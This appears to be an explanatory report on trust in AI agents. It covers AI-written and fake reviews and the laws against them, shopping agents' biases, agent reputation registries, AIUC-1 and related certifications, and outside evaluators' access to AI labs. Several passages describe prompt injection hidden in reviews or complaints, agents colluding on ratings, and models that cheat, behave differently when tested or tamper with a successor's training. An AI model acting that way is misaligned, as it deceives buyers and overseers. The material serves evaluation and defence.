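Readers seem to care whether a person or an AI wrote a review. Knight and colleagues found that reviews flagged as AI-written got fewer "useful" votes on Yelp and fewer "helpful" votes on Amazon, then ran experiments to find out why. In the first, participants read reviews by people and by AI, with some of each labelled correctly and some incorrectly. They rated reviews lower when the label named AI as the author, regardless of who had written them. Without the AI label, they rated AI-written reviews as highly as human ones.

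In the second experiment, the label attributed each review to a person, an AI, or a person whose text an AI had edited. Readers marked down the edited reviews, though less than the fully AI-written ones. The penalty largely disappeared when the label also described the review as coming from a "verified in-person experience". Readers apparently objected less to AI wording than to the suspicion that the reviewer hadn't eaten the meal.

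A site that bans AI wording would therefore lose some honest reviews, including those from people who write poorly in the site's language, and would keep fake reviews written by people. Checking that the reviewer was a customer addresses the problem more directly.

### Fake-review law

The US rule on fake reviews makes the same distinction. The Consumer Reviews Rule, issued by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, took effect in October 2024. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, it prohibits fake reviews and reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience. Spero therefore goes too far in describing AI-generated reviews as illegal under federal law. The rule also covers reviews by insiders who hide their connection to the company, and it bars businesses from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or suppressing negative ones.

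Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Mondaq. If a court counted each fake review as a violation, 100 of them could cost $5.3 million, so even a 1% chance of the full penalty would outweigh a $50,000 gain. But the FTC has brought few cases. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) counted one case under the rule by late December 2025, when the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies. The FTC has since joined the Justice Department and Illinois in seeking civil penalties from Premium Home Service, Inside Privacy reports.

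The FTC has also retreated from holding AI companies responsible for their users' reviews. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reports that the FTC sued the maker of Rytr, an AI writing tool, alleging that some subscribers had used it to produce hundreds or even thousands of reviews, including for garage-door repair companies and sellers of "replica" designer handbags. The company settled, but in December 2025 the FTC found that the company was not responsible for such reviews, according to DLA Piper.

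The UK banned fake reviews in April 2025, along with paid reviews that don't disclose the payment. The ban also covers hiding negative reviews and displaying misleading star ratings. Businesses that publish reviews must take "reasonable and proportionate steps" against fakes, and the law firm Cripps says that larger and riskier sites must do more. The regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

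The CMA first checked more than 100 review publishers and sent advisory letters to 54, of which 90% made changes. In March 2026 it opened investigations into five companies. It is examining whether one-star reviews moderated by Feefo, a review company, were missing from the car-sales site Autotrader, and whether Dignity, which runs crematoria, asked staff to write positive reviews. The other two cases concern inflated star ratings on the delivery service Just Eat and undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews of Pasta Evangelists. None of the allegations involves AI. According to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), all five were still open in October and the CMA had not announced any findings.

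Review sites have mixed motives for enforcing the rules. According to research described by UCLA Anderson Review, Amazon polices fake reviews but also benefits from them. In theory, its revenue is highest when there are many fakes and customers still believe them.

### When agents read the reviews

People increasingly leave shopping to software. When Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November 2026, the regulator confirmed that consumer law applies to such agents (CMA, 2026). A shop might use a similar agent to choose a refund service.

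*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measured how shopping agents built on leading models choose between products. The agents responded to prices, ratings and reviews in the expected directions, but how strongly they responded varied widely between models. Endorsements also swayed their choices. A product's position on the page had a large effect too. Agents tended to favour the top row, though the preferred position differed between models, and changing the interface did not easily remove the bias.

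Upgrading a model could change an agent's choices even if the provider stays the same. A vendor could test a popular shopping agent to learn whether 50 more reviews or a better position would win more sales, then pay for whichever is cheaper. The shop can protect itself by giving its agent the same list of vendors in several random orders and rejecting any choice that changes with the order. Reviews can also contain hidden instructions to the agent, like the inserted text that raised AI graders' marks.

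Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace (2025)* is an open-source simulation in which customers' agents search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, negotiate and pay. Unlike a test that uses a fixed product page, it can show how agents respond to claims that a seller makes in conversation. Researchers can use it to test how vulnerable each model is to manipulation, and how much value buyers gain or lose as a result.

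### When agents rate each other

An agent that hires another agent could also review it. Agents would produce far more ratings than people do, but they may be too generous. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI (2025)* had language-model agents play customers using Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, and compared them with people doing the same tasks. An agent and a person picked the same product in only 1.3% of cases, and the agents gave more uniformly positive accounts of the experience.

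Generous ratings make good and bad services harder to tell apart. Suppose one service succeeds 90% of the time and another 60%. If raters report half of each service's failures as successes, the services appear to succeed 95% and 80% of the time, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15.

Agents also need somewhere to leave ratings that any other agent can read. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the public blockchain Ethereum, provides three shared registries. An agent's owner lists the agent in the identity registry, with a link to a file describing its services. A client finds the agent there, pays it, perhaps through the x402 payment system, and leaves feedback in the reputation registry. The validation registry is for outside checks of the agent's work. No company controls who may register or leave feedback.

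Xiong (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the registries on three blockchains up to May 2026. Most registrations were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file and at least one working service.

Xiong found that ratings in the reputation registry did not share a common scale. If one client records 4 out of 5 as "4" and another records 80 out of 100 as "80", the ratings are equivalent, but their average of 42 is meaningless. Few ratings had a verifiable transaction behind them, and manipulating a reputation cost very little. Xiong concluded that the registry in its current form could not serve as a signal of trust.

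Free identities also make collusion easy. If one owner registers 20 agents and has each rate the other 19 as good, every agent scores 20/21, or 0.95, without serving any customers.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance (2026)* proposes that an agent's identity should include its operator, its model or software version, the tasks it may perform and evidence of its past behaviour, in addition to a name or payment account. Clients could then discount ratings that agents with the same operator give each other, and a score earned with one model would not automatically carry over to its replacement. But someone would have to check who the operator is, which a registry open to everyone does not do.

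### Making fake ratings expensive

In the refund example, a bad vendor can gain up to $50,000 a month by passing for a good one. If 100 fake reviews are enough, each must cost more than $500 to make even one month of fraud unprofitable. AI has cut the cost of writing a review to almost nothing, so a defence has to add a cost elsewhere.

**Verified purchase** requires a reviewer to buy the product first. Lerman and colleagues found that ratings in verified reviews barely changed after OpenAI's releases, as one would expect if verification keeps out cheap AI fakes. But a seller can pay for the purchase. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes sellers who recruit reviewers on Facebook, offering free products or commissions for five-star reviews. Those reviewers may have a real order to show. In Spero's sample, 93% of the AI-written reviews carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge, but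 without the rate for human-written reviews, this does not show how much the badge helps.

Verification is even weaker for software, because a vendor can buy from itself. Suppose a vendor's friends each pay $200 for a trial through a marketplace that keeps 15%. The vendor gets $170 back, so each fake verified review costs $30. A hundred of them cost $3,000, far less than the $50,000 at stake.

Verified reviews may also be too positive without being fake. On Trustpilot, unverified reviews gave the same companies about one star less than verified ones. Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses may invite satisfied customers to leave verified reviews, or that unhappy customers prefer to stay anonymous.

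**Deposits** are money that reviewers lose if the site catches them lying. If the site catches one fake in ten, the deposit must exceed $5,000 for a fake review to cost more than $500 on average. Honest reviewers with a 2% chance of being falsely accused would then lose an average of $100 per review, and most would not bother writing one. Taking the deposit from sellers makes more sense. If the deposit were $100,000, a vendor that abandoned a bad record and started again under a new name would lose two months' gain from the fraud. Someone trustworthy still has to decide when a seller forfeits the deposit.

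**Weighting by history** gives more influence to reviewers with a long record. If new accounts count for a tenth as much as established ones, the 100 fakes in the first example raise the mediocre service's score only from 0.50 to 0.54. But the site also discounts honest newcomers, and fraudsters can buy old accounts or spend months building a record with harmless reviews. A ring of agents can also rate each other until they all look experienced. The site can limit this by giving full weight only to reviewers it has identified and to reviewers who have done business with someone in that identified group.

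Yelp and Amazon already give badges to selected reviewers. Knight and colleagues tracked the same Yelp reviewers over time and found that using more AI reduced "useful" votes only for those without a badge. This suggests that readers trust the badges, but it does not show that badge holders write fewer fake reviews.

**Signed transaction records** can prove that one account paid another a certain amount at a certain time, and a signature on the review can prove that it came from the paying account. This would prevent people who never paid from leaving feedback, but a vendor could still pay itself, and a genuine payment does not show whether the work was good.

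The shop would learn more if other shops signed records of how many of the agent's decisions their staff had checked and how many were wrong. If ten shops each checked 300 random decisions and found no mistakes, they could together rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher for the same version of the agent handling similar requests. This works only if the vendor doesn't choose which shops report.

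## Certification of AI agents

Few shops will check hundreds of an agent's decisions for the benefit of strangers. With certification, a single verifier checks them for every buyer.

The vendor of a refund agent might show a shop an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report or an AIUC-1 certificate. These look alike on a sales page, but ISO/IEC 42001 covers how the vendor manages its AI work, SOC 2 covers the controls over its service, and AIUC-1 covers the agent's behaviour.

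### Management, controls and behaviour

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard published in December 2023. To be certified, an organisation sets up an "AI management system", which consists of its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* stresses that the certificate applies to this system and not to any model or product. The standard lists 38 controls, and the organisation declares which of them apply to it.

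An auditor then reads the documents, meets the people responsible and samples evidence that they follow the procedures. The main stage takes from three to more than nine days, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, and the certificate lasts three years, with annual checks. National accreditation bodies approve the firms that issue certificates. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for instance, lists ISO 42001 accreditations from ANAB (American), RvA (Dutch) and UKAS (British).

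An ISO 42001 auditor could confirm that the refund agent's vendor has a procedure for investigating wrong refunds and follows it. A vendor whose agent gets 3% of requests wrong could still pass, as long as it records the mistakes and works on them.

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. A licensed accountant examines a company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A "Type 1" report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a "Type 2" report also covers how well they worked over a period of months. The accountant gives an opinion and lists the controls that failed, so a customer who reads the whole report learns more than they would from a pass mark.

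Only the security part of SOC 2 is compulsory. The vendor may leave out processing integrity, which covers whether a system handles transactions completely and accurately and is the part closest to the shop's worry about wrong refunds. SOC 2 also covers few of the ways agents fail. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that risks such as unauthorised actions by an agent fall outside SOC 2's scope.

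The AICPA is trying to close that gap. In October 2026 it published a draft with new "points of focus" on prompt manipulation, poisoned data, model monitoring and automated decisions (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). Points of focus help an accountant apply the criteria but are not requirements. If the AICPA approves the draft, it will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt it earlier. A shop could therefore still receive SOC 2 reports in 2028 that do not cover these risks. The AICPA is also revising its rules on how a vendor describes the system under examination (*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

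AIUC-1 is a standard written for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | An organisation's management of AI | Controls over a service | An agent and the controls around it |
| Main evidence | Policies, interviews, internal audits, records of corrections | Tests of controls, such as who can change the system | Code, settings, logs, policies and results of attacks on the agent |
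| Auditor | A certification body | A licensed accounting firm | An audit firm, while AIUC runs the technical tests |
| Who approves the auditor | National accreditation bodies | State licensing boards | AIUC |
| Result | A certificate | A report with an opinion | A certificate and a report |
| Period | Three years, with annual checks | A past date or period | 12 months, with tests at least every three months |

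AIUC approves its own auditors, which is unusual. As Zeltser points out, no outside accreditation body backs AIUC-1, so its claim to be a standard rests on AIUC's own authority. AIUC's other roles as author, tester, issuer and insurer also give it conflicting interests.

### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas. The examples below are based on ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1* and on descriptions by Aguardic, a compliance software company.

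| Area | Examples of requirements | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Contracts and policies on the use of data | The vendor may use customers' addresses only for refunds |
| Security | Outside tests with attacks, and limits on access | A customer cannot trick the agent into paying |
| Safety | Tests before launch, blocks on harmful or off-topic output, human review of high-risk cases | The agent passes a report of an injury to staff |
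| Reliability | Safeguards against invented facts and unsafe actions | The agent does not make up a returns rule |
| Accountability | Plans for AI failures, and checks on suppliers | A named person takes charge when refunds go wrong |
| Society | Blocks on help with malware or weapons of mass destruction | Little bearing on refunds |

Reliability is the area that matters most to the shop, and it has only four requirements:

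- D001 requires safeguards against hallucinated outputs, which are statements that a model has made up.
- D002 requires outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months.
- D003 requires limits on unsafe tool calls, the commands through which an agent acts on other software.
- D004 requires outside experts to test tool calls at least every three months.

For D001, an auditor may ask for "code or configuration showing groundedness validation", according to Prediction Guard (2026), which sells such software. Groundedness validation compares the agent's response with a trusted source before it is sent. In the refund agent, it might stop a message giving a delivery date that does not match the order record.

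myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, which reproduces the wording of D002, shows that the testers' report must cover the risks tested, the method, the findings and the vendor's progress on fixing them. The wording sets no maximum rate of hallucinations. A vendor therefore has to test, document and repair, but D002 does not say how good the agent must be at the end.

D004 covers unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*. An ordinary wrong refund may fit neither D002 nor D004. Suppose a customer sends a photograph of a scratched table leg, and the agent refunds $200 for delivery damage when experienced staff would have seen wear from use. The agent had permission to pay, stayed within its limit and quoted the order record correctly, so a tester looking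 for invented facts and forbidden actions could miss the poor judgement.

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The first-quarter 2026 revision changed 26 requirements, according to AI Era's *AIUC-1*. It also sorted evidence into legal, technical, operational and third-party categories, and added a questionnaire that matches the requirements to what an agent can do. Frequent revision lets AIUC respond to new attacks, but two agents certified six months apart may have met different requirements. The shop should ask which version an agent was certified against, as it would for a benchmark score.

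### The refund agent's path to a certificate

Suppose the vendor sells a refund agent, a telephone agent and a shopping assistant. It first chooses which to certify. Companies with several agents typically begin with the riskiest, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop AIUC-1. For this vendor, that is the refund agent, because it moves money.

The agent's abilities then determine which requirements apply. D002 applies to agents that generate text or speech, and D004 to those that automate tasks. The refund agent does both. A version that only drafted decisions for staff to approve might not need the tool-call tests.

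Next, AIUC's staff compare the vendor's policies, technical documents, safeguards and testing procedures with the standard, and help the vendor add whatever is missing. For example, they might find that only a sentence in the agent's instructions stops it from refunding an order twice. A language model can fail to follow its instructions, so the vendor would change the payment software to reject a second refund.

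In the technical tests that come next, a tester playing a customer might claim to be the shop's manager, hide a command in a complaint, ask for a neighbour's address or demand a discount that never existed. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, lists hallucinations, prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an outsider's commands), unsafe tool use, data leaks and overall reliability among the subjects tested. The vendor fixes the weaknesses before certification.

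The auditor gathers the legal, operational and technical evidence, judges it against the standard and sends a report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. According to *AIUC-1*, a Zeno.FM podcast episode with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani and an auditor from Schellman, the report runs to 100 pages. The shop should ask for the report, because the certificate doesn't include the findings.

The Cloud Security Alliance estimates that AIUC-1 certification takes most organisations four to eight weeks, while *AIUC-1 Certification*, from Intercom's customer-service agent Fin, gives four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, provided that technical tests take place at least every three months. Aguardic counts six requirements for quarterly outside testing (one in security, three in safety and two in reliability) and calls them the most expensive part of compliance. Under a partnership with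 AIUC, the Cloud Security Alliance also lists certificates in its public STAR registry, where buyers can check vendors' claims.

### Who has been certified

Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, announced its AIUC-1 certificate in May 2026. KPMG (2026) announced one in August for aIQ Capture, a platform it had built for itself, and named Fin, the legal AI company Harvey and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable as other holders. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, is also certified. Bramwell (2026) reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that the accounting software company joined them in November.

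Fieldguide announced that it was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to be certified, KPMG that it was the first Big Four accounting firm, and BlackLine that it was the first agentic platform for financial operations. Being first sets a vendor apart from uncertified rivals, but once most rivals are certified, buyers will need the results behind each certificate to choose among them.

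More firms are starting to audit AI agents. Schellman was the first auditor AIUC approved, and Sensiba (2026) announced its full approval in November. BSI audits the policies and operational controls for AIUC-1, while other firms test the agent by attacking it.

The AICPA gave AIUC-1 its most prominent endorsement on 19 October 2026, when it launched a joint offering with AIUC. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes the offering as a combination of the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 reviews for AI agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). A shop could get evidence about both the vendor's service and its agent in one package, instead of working out how two separate reports fit together.

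Adoption shows that vendors find the certificate worth having, perhaps because large customers ask for it, but it is weaker evidence of the agents' quality. Zeltser advises vendors that buyer demand is the clearest reason to seek certification, and that getting certified early lets a vendor shape discussions about security even when no buyer has asked for a certificate.

### Which agent the certificate covers

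Zeltser observes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to submit. The vendor also chooses the tools, data and setting that the audit covers. KPMG's certificate, for example, applies to aIQ Capture, not to every AI system in the firm.

This freedom can mislead a buyer even if nobody lies. Suppose the vendor certifies its refund agent with a payment limit of $50 and a clean test database. The shop then raises the limit to $500, connects its own order records and adds another company's fraud-checking agent. The certificate is still valid and the product has the same name, but nobody has tested the combination the shop uses.

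Defenders can fairly reply that ISO 42001 and SOC 2 also let the organisation choose the scope, and that no verifier could examine every customer's setup. A narrow, well-described scope is also better than a broad, vague one. AIUC's scoping questionnaire should make it harder to leave out requirements that match the agent's abilities, but it cannot stop a vendor from submitting only its best product and selling the others uncertified.

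In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, AIUC recommended that banks and other financial institutions end each review of an important or high-risk AI use with a conclusion specific to that deployment, and update it. The same reasoning applies to the shop, so the vendor's certificate can supply evidence for the shop's own review but cannot replace it.

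Zeltser suggests buyers find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. In the refund case, the shop should compare that list with its own contract and settings. If the audit covered a different model or a lower payment limit, the shop should ask for new tests of the setup it will use.

### Attacks and everyday mistakes

KPMG's platform went through more than 900 technical tests, and Fieldguide says certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. Testers choose adversarial scenarios for their difficulty and spread them over many subjects, so the share that an agent fails is not an estimate of its failure rate at work. By contrast, if an agent made no mistakes on 900 randomly chosen refund requests, the shop using it could rule out an error rate above about 1 in 300 for such requests.

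The ranking of two agents can even reverse. Suppose 50 of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests are attempts to trick the agent and the other 9,950 are ordinary:

| | Agent built to resist attacks | Agent careful with ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fails when attacked | 1% | 10% |
| Wrong on ordinary requests | 3% | 0.5% |
| Wrong refunds from attacks | 0.5 a month | 5 a month |
| Wrong refunds from ordinary requests | 298.5 a month | about 50 a month |
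| Monthly loss at $200 each | $59,800 | $10,950 |

The attack-resistant agent would do ten times better in adversarial tests but cost the shop more than five times as much. At $200 a mistake, it would be cheaper only if more than about 2,170 of the 10,000 requests were attacks.

Repairs made during certification also make the results harder to interpret. Suppose the agent fails 40 of 1,000 scenarios, and the vendor fixes it until it passes all 40. The agent is probably better than before, but it could still fail new scenarios, because the vendor may have blocked particular phrases without fixing the underlying weakness. The shop should ask whether the testers ran new scenarios after the repairs, since those would show whether the weakness remains.

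Adversarial testing can find rare, serious failures that ordinary samples miss. A random sample of 300 of the shop's requests would contain only one or two attacks. It might contain no attempt to get another customer's address, even though a single leak could cost far more than $200. A few hundred deliberate attempts could expose this kind of weakness before a criminal finds it.

Sensiba also argues that AIUC-1 is the only certification that requires both a review of production code, settings and logs by an approved auditor and a test of the agent against thousands of adversarial prompts. Sensiba earns money from these audits, but the combination is useful. By reading the code, an auditor can confirm that the payment software will reject a second refund whatever the agent requests, which testing with prompts cannot prove. Logs could also provide an everyday error rate if the auditor drew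 a random sample of past decisions and had experienced staff judge each one, but not if the auditor only checked that the vendor keeps logs.

Some requirements do not involve the agent's behaviour. Aguardic counts 26 controls that software cannot automate, because they depend on legal documents, management decisions or outside parties such as testers. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society areas, and advises buyers to look at the testing behind them.

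### After the audit

A vendor can replace the model inside its agent the day after a quarterly test. Suppose the change raises the error rate from 0.5% to 3%. The shop then pays 250 extra wrong refunds a month, worth $50,000, and could lose $150,000 before the next test. If the change happens at a random time between tests, the average loss is $75,000.

Quarterly testing is still an advantage of AIUC-1, because ISO 42001 checks are a year apart and a SOC 2 report covers only a period that has already ended. The testing would protect the shop best against new vulnerabilities to attack, since so much of it consists of adversarial scenarios, but it could miss a rise in ordinary mistakes.

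Zeltser adds that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer should ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test. A vendor could also commit to new tests whenever it replaces the model, changes its instructions or gives it another tool. This would be closer to Brundage and colleagues' proposal that audit findings lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. The shop can use its contract to require these tests and advance notice of each change, and can check a sample of decisions itself after the change.

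### Whether certified agents fail less often

There appears to be no public data on whether certified agents fail less often than uncertified ones. KPMG's announcement gives the number of tests but not how many the platform failed or how it performed in use afterwards. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* makes the more modest claim that the certificate shows an organisation takes AI governance seriously and has implemented and tested controls.

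Comparing certified agents with uncertified ones would not show whether certification improves agents, because careful vendors are more likely to seek it and their agents might make fewer mistakes even if the process changed nothing. The certificate would still be useful to buyers as a sign of a careful vendor. A better study would test the same agents on fresh, ordinary requests before and after certification, and test similar agents whose vendors had not yet applied over the same period. AIUC and its auditors are well placed to run such a study because they see agents before and after repairs.

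A certificate does not have to be very accurate to help the market. In the lemons example, half the refund agents on sale were good, and good vendors would stay only if at least 60% were. Suppose certification is free, and every good agent earns a certificate along with two-thirds of the bad ones. Exactly 60% of certified agents are then good, which is just enough to keep good vendors in the market.

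Certification costs money, so it has to screen out enough bad agents to justify its cost. If it turned away half the bad agents, two-thirds of certified agents would be good. A shop would then pay up to about $43,300 a month for a certified agent, leaving a good vendor with costs of $40,000 about $3,300 a month to pay for the certificate. If bad agents passed as often as good ones, the certificate would add to every vendor's costs without helping the shop identify good agents. Something close to this could happen with agents that resist attacks but misjudge ordinary requests.

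The shop can combine a certificate with its own test. Suppose it considers only certified agents, two-thirds of which are good, and gives one the trial described earlier, allowing at most four mistakes on 300 old requests. A good agent passes about 98% of the time and a bad one about 5%, so an agent that passes has roughly a 97.5% chance of being good. Without the certificate, the chance after passing would be about 95%. Most of the shop's confidence about wrong refunds would therefore come from its own 25 hours of work. The certificate would add more assurance about attacks and data leaks, which the trial would hardly test.

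## What outside evaluators are allowed to see inside AI companies

A certificate for the refund agent covers the product its vendor built, usually on a language model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The vendor's auditor normally cannot find out how the model's developer trained it, what went wrong when the developer's own staff used it, or which model will replace it. A fault in the model could affect every shop whose agent runs on it. The developer holds the records, so an outside evaluator's verdict depends on what the developer agrees to show.

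### What each kind of access can establish

Suppose a tester sends the refund agent 1,000 messages that try to trick it into paying, and it pays four times. The tester cannot tell whether the model refused the other requests or a separate filter blocked the payments. The vendor supplies a version with the filter switched off, and that version pays 400 times on the same messages. The filter had therefore been stopping 99% of the bad payments, and a fraudster who got past it would succeed 40% of the time.

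Evaluators ask AI developers for model versions without safeguards because a public model's refusal to help with a cyberattack does not show whether it could have helped.

| Access | What an evaluator can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public model | How often it misbehaves on the evaluator's requests | Whether the model or a filter prevents misbehaviour |
| A version without safeguards | What the model can do when nothing stops it | How it behaves in daily use inside the company |
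| The model's written reasoning | Whether it cheated, or noticed that it was in a test | Any reasoning it does not write down |
| Internal records | Past incidents, training changes and unpublished tests | Records the company did not hand over |
| Interviews with staff | What the records mean and where else to look | What staff do not know or will not say |
| Unreleased models | Problems that arise before the public sees the model | Models the company did not share |

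Some evaluations use only a small part of this access. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, with ten business days of access to the model and its reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, so it based its verdict mainly on Anthropic's information and on what it knew about earlier models. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

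*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release comes too late for some risks. A model could do damage while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to incidents, which evaluators cannot learn by querying a model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo therefore proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with the access of an employee. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it has a stake in the argument.

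### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a way to describe how much an evaluator's verdict can support. It defines an audit as third-party work that both verifies a developer's safety and security claims and judges its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep, secure access to non-public information. Under this definition, running a benchmark on a public model is not an audit. The proposal covers the whole company, including models the company uses but never sells, because poor security or bad decisions can cause harm, as can a model.

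The proposal grades audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information, and speaks mainly about a particular system | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
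| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In the refund case, an AAL-1 auditor might test the agent and read the error log that the vendor provides. An AAL-2 auditor might also choose which decisions to inspect and question the engineers. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that the vendor does not keep a second log showing worse results, which is much harder. The level describes confidence in the finding, so a company could get a favorable report at AAL-1 and an unfavorable one at AAL-2.

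Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting secrets by showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI model could also summarise documents that the company will not share directly, although someone would have to check the summaries for the kinds of error that AI graders make. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report.

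### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, frontier AI companies promised outside evaluators employee-like access (Apollo Research, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic, which had also signed a White House accord on outside evaluation, announced the next month that it had begun giving METR such access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues.

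Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators station examiners in the largest banks. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, METR gets its access through an agreement with the company it examines.

OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower assignment than METR has at Anthropic:

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
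|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data, records and researchers | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
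| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, with a handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts | One report, with possible redactions and nothing about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Independent publication, subject to OpenAI's redactions and requests for delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some made public |

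Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. The agreements are pilots, though, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to conduct a broader assessment in early 2027. A narrow assignment can also produce a firm answer to a narrow question. METR, for instance, will set its own priorities within the training run it examines.

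The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a larger limitation. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but the public will not hear about faults it finds only there. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Delays matter too, because a shop choosing an agent has little use for a finding about a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

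Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also cannot publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo can verify this from logs, it can report it. If no logs exist and OpenAI will not confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm it and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule keeps rumours and honest mistakes out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish employees' statements that contradict company documents.

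Such testimony depends on employees' willingness to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. But employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, and the evaluator may never find out what they left out.

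### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed result of this kind of access so far, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, and took no payment. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

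Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received a chance to use those models. Earlier in the year, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies had let METR test their strongest internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. An evaluator can therefore have extensive access to records but little access to models, so a phrase such as "high access" needs a list of what the evaluator saw.

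METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

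| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
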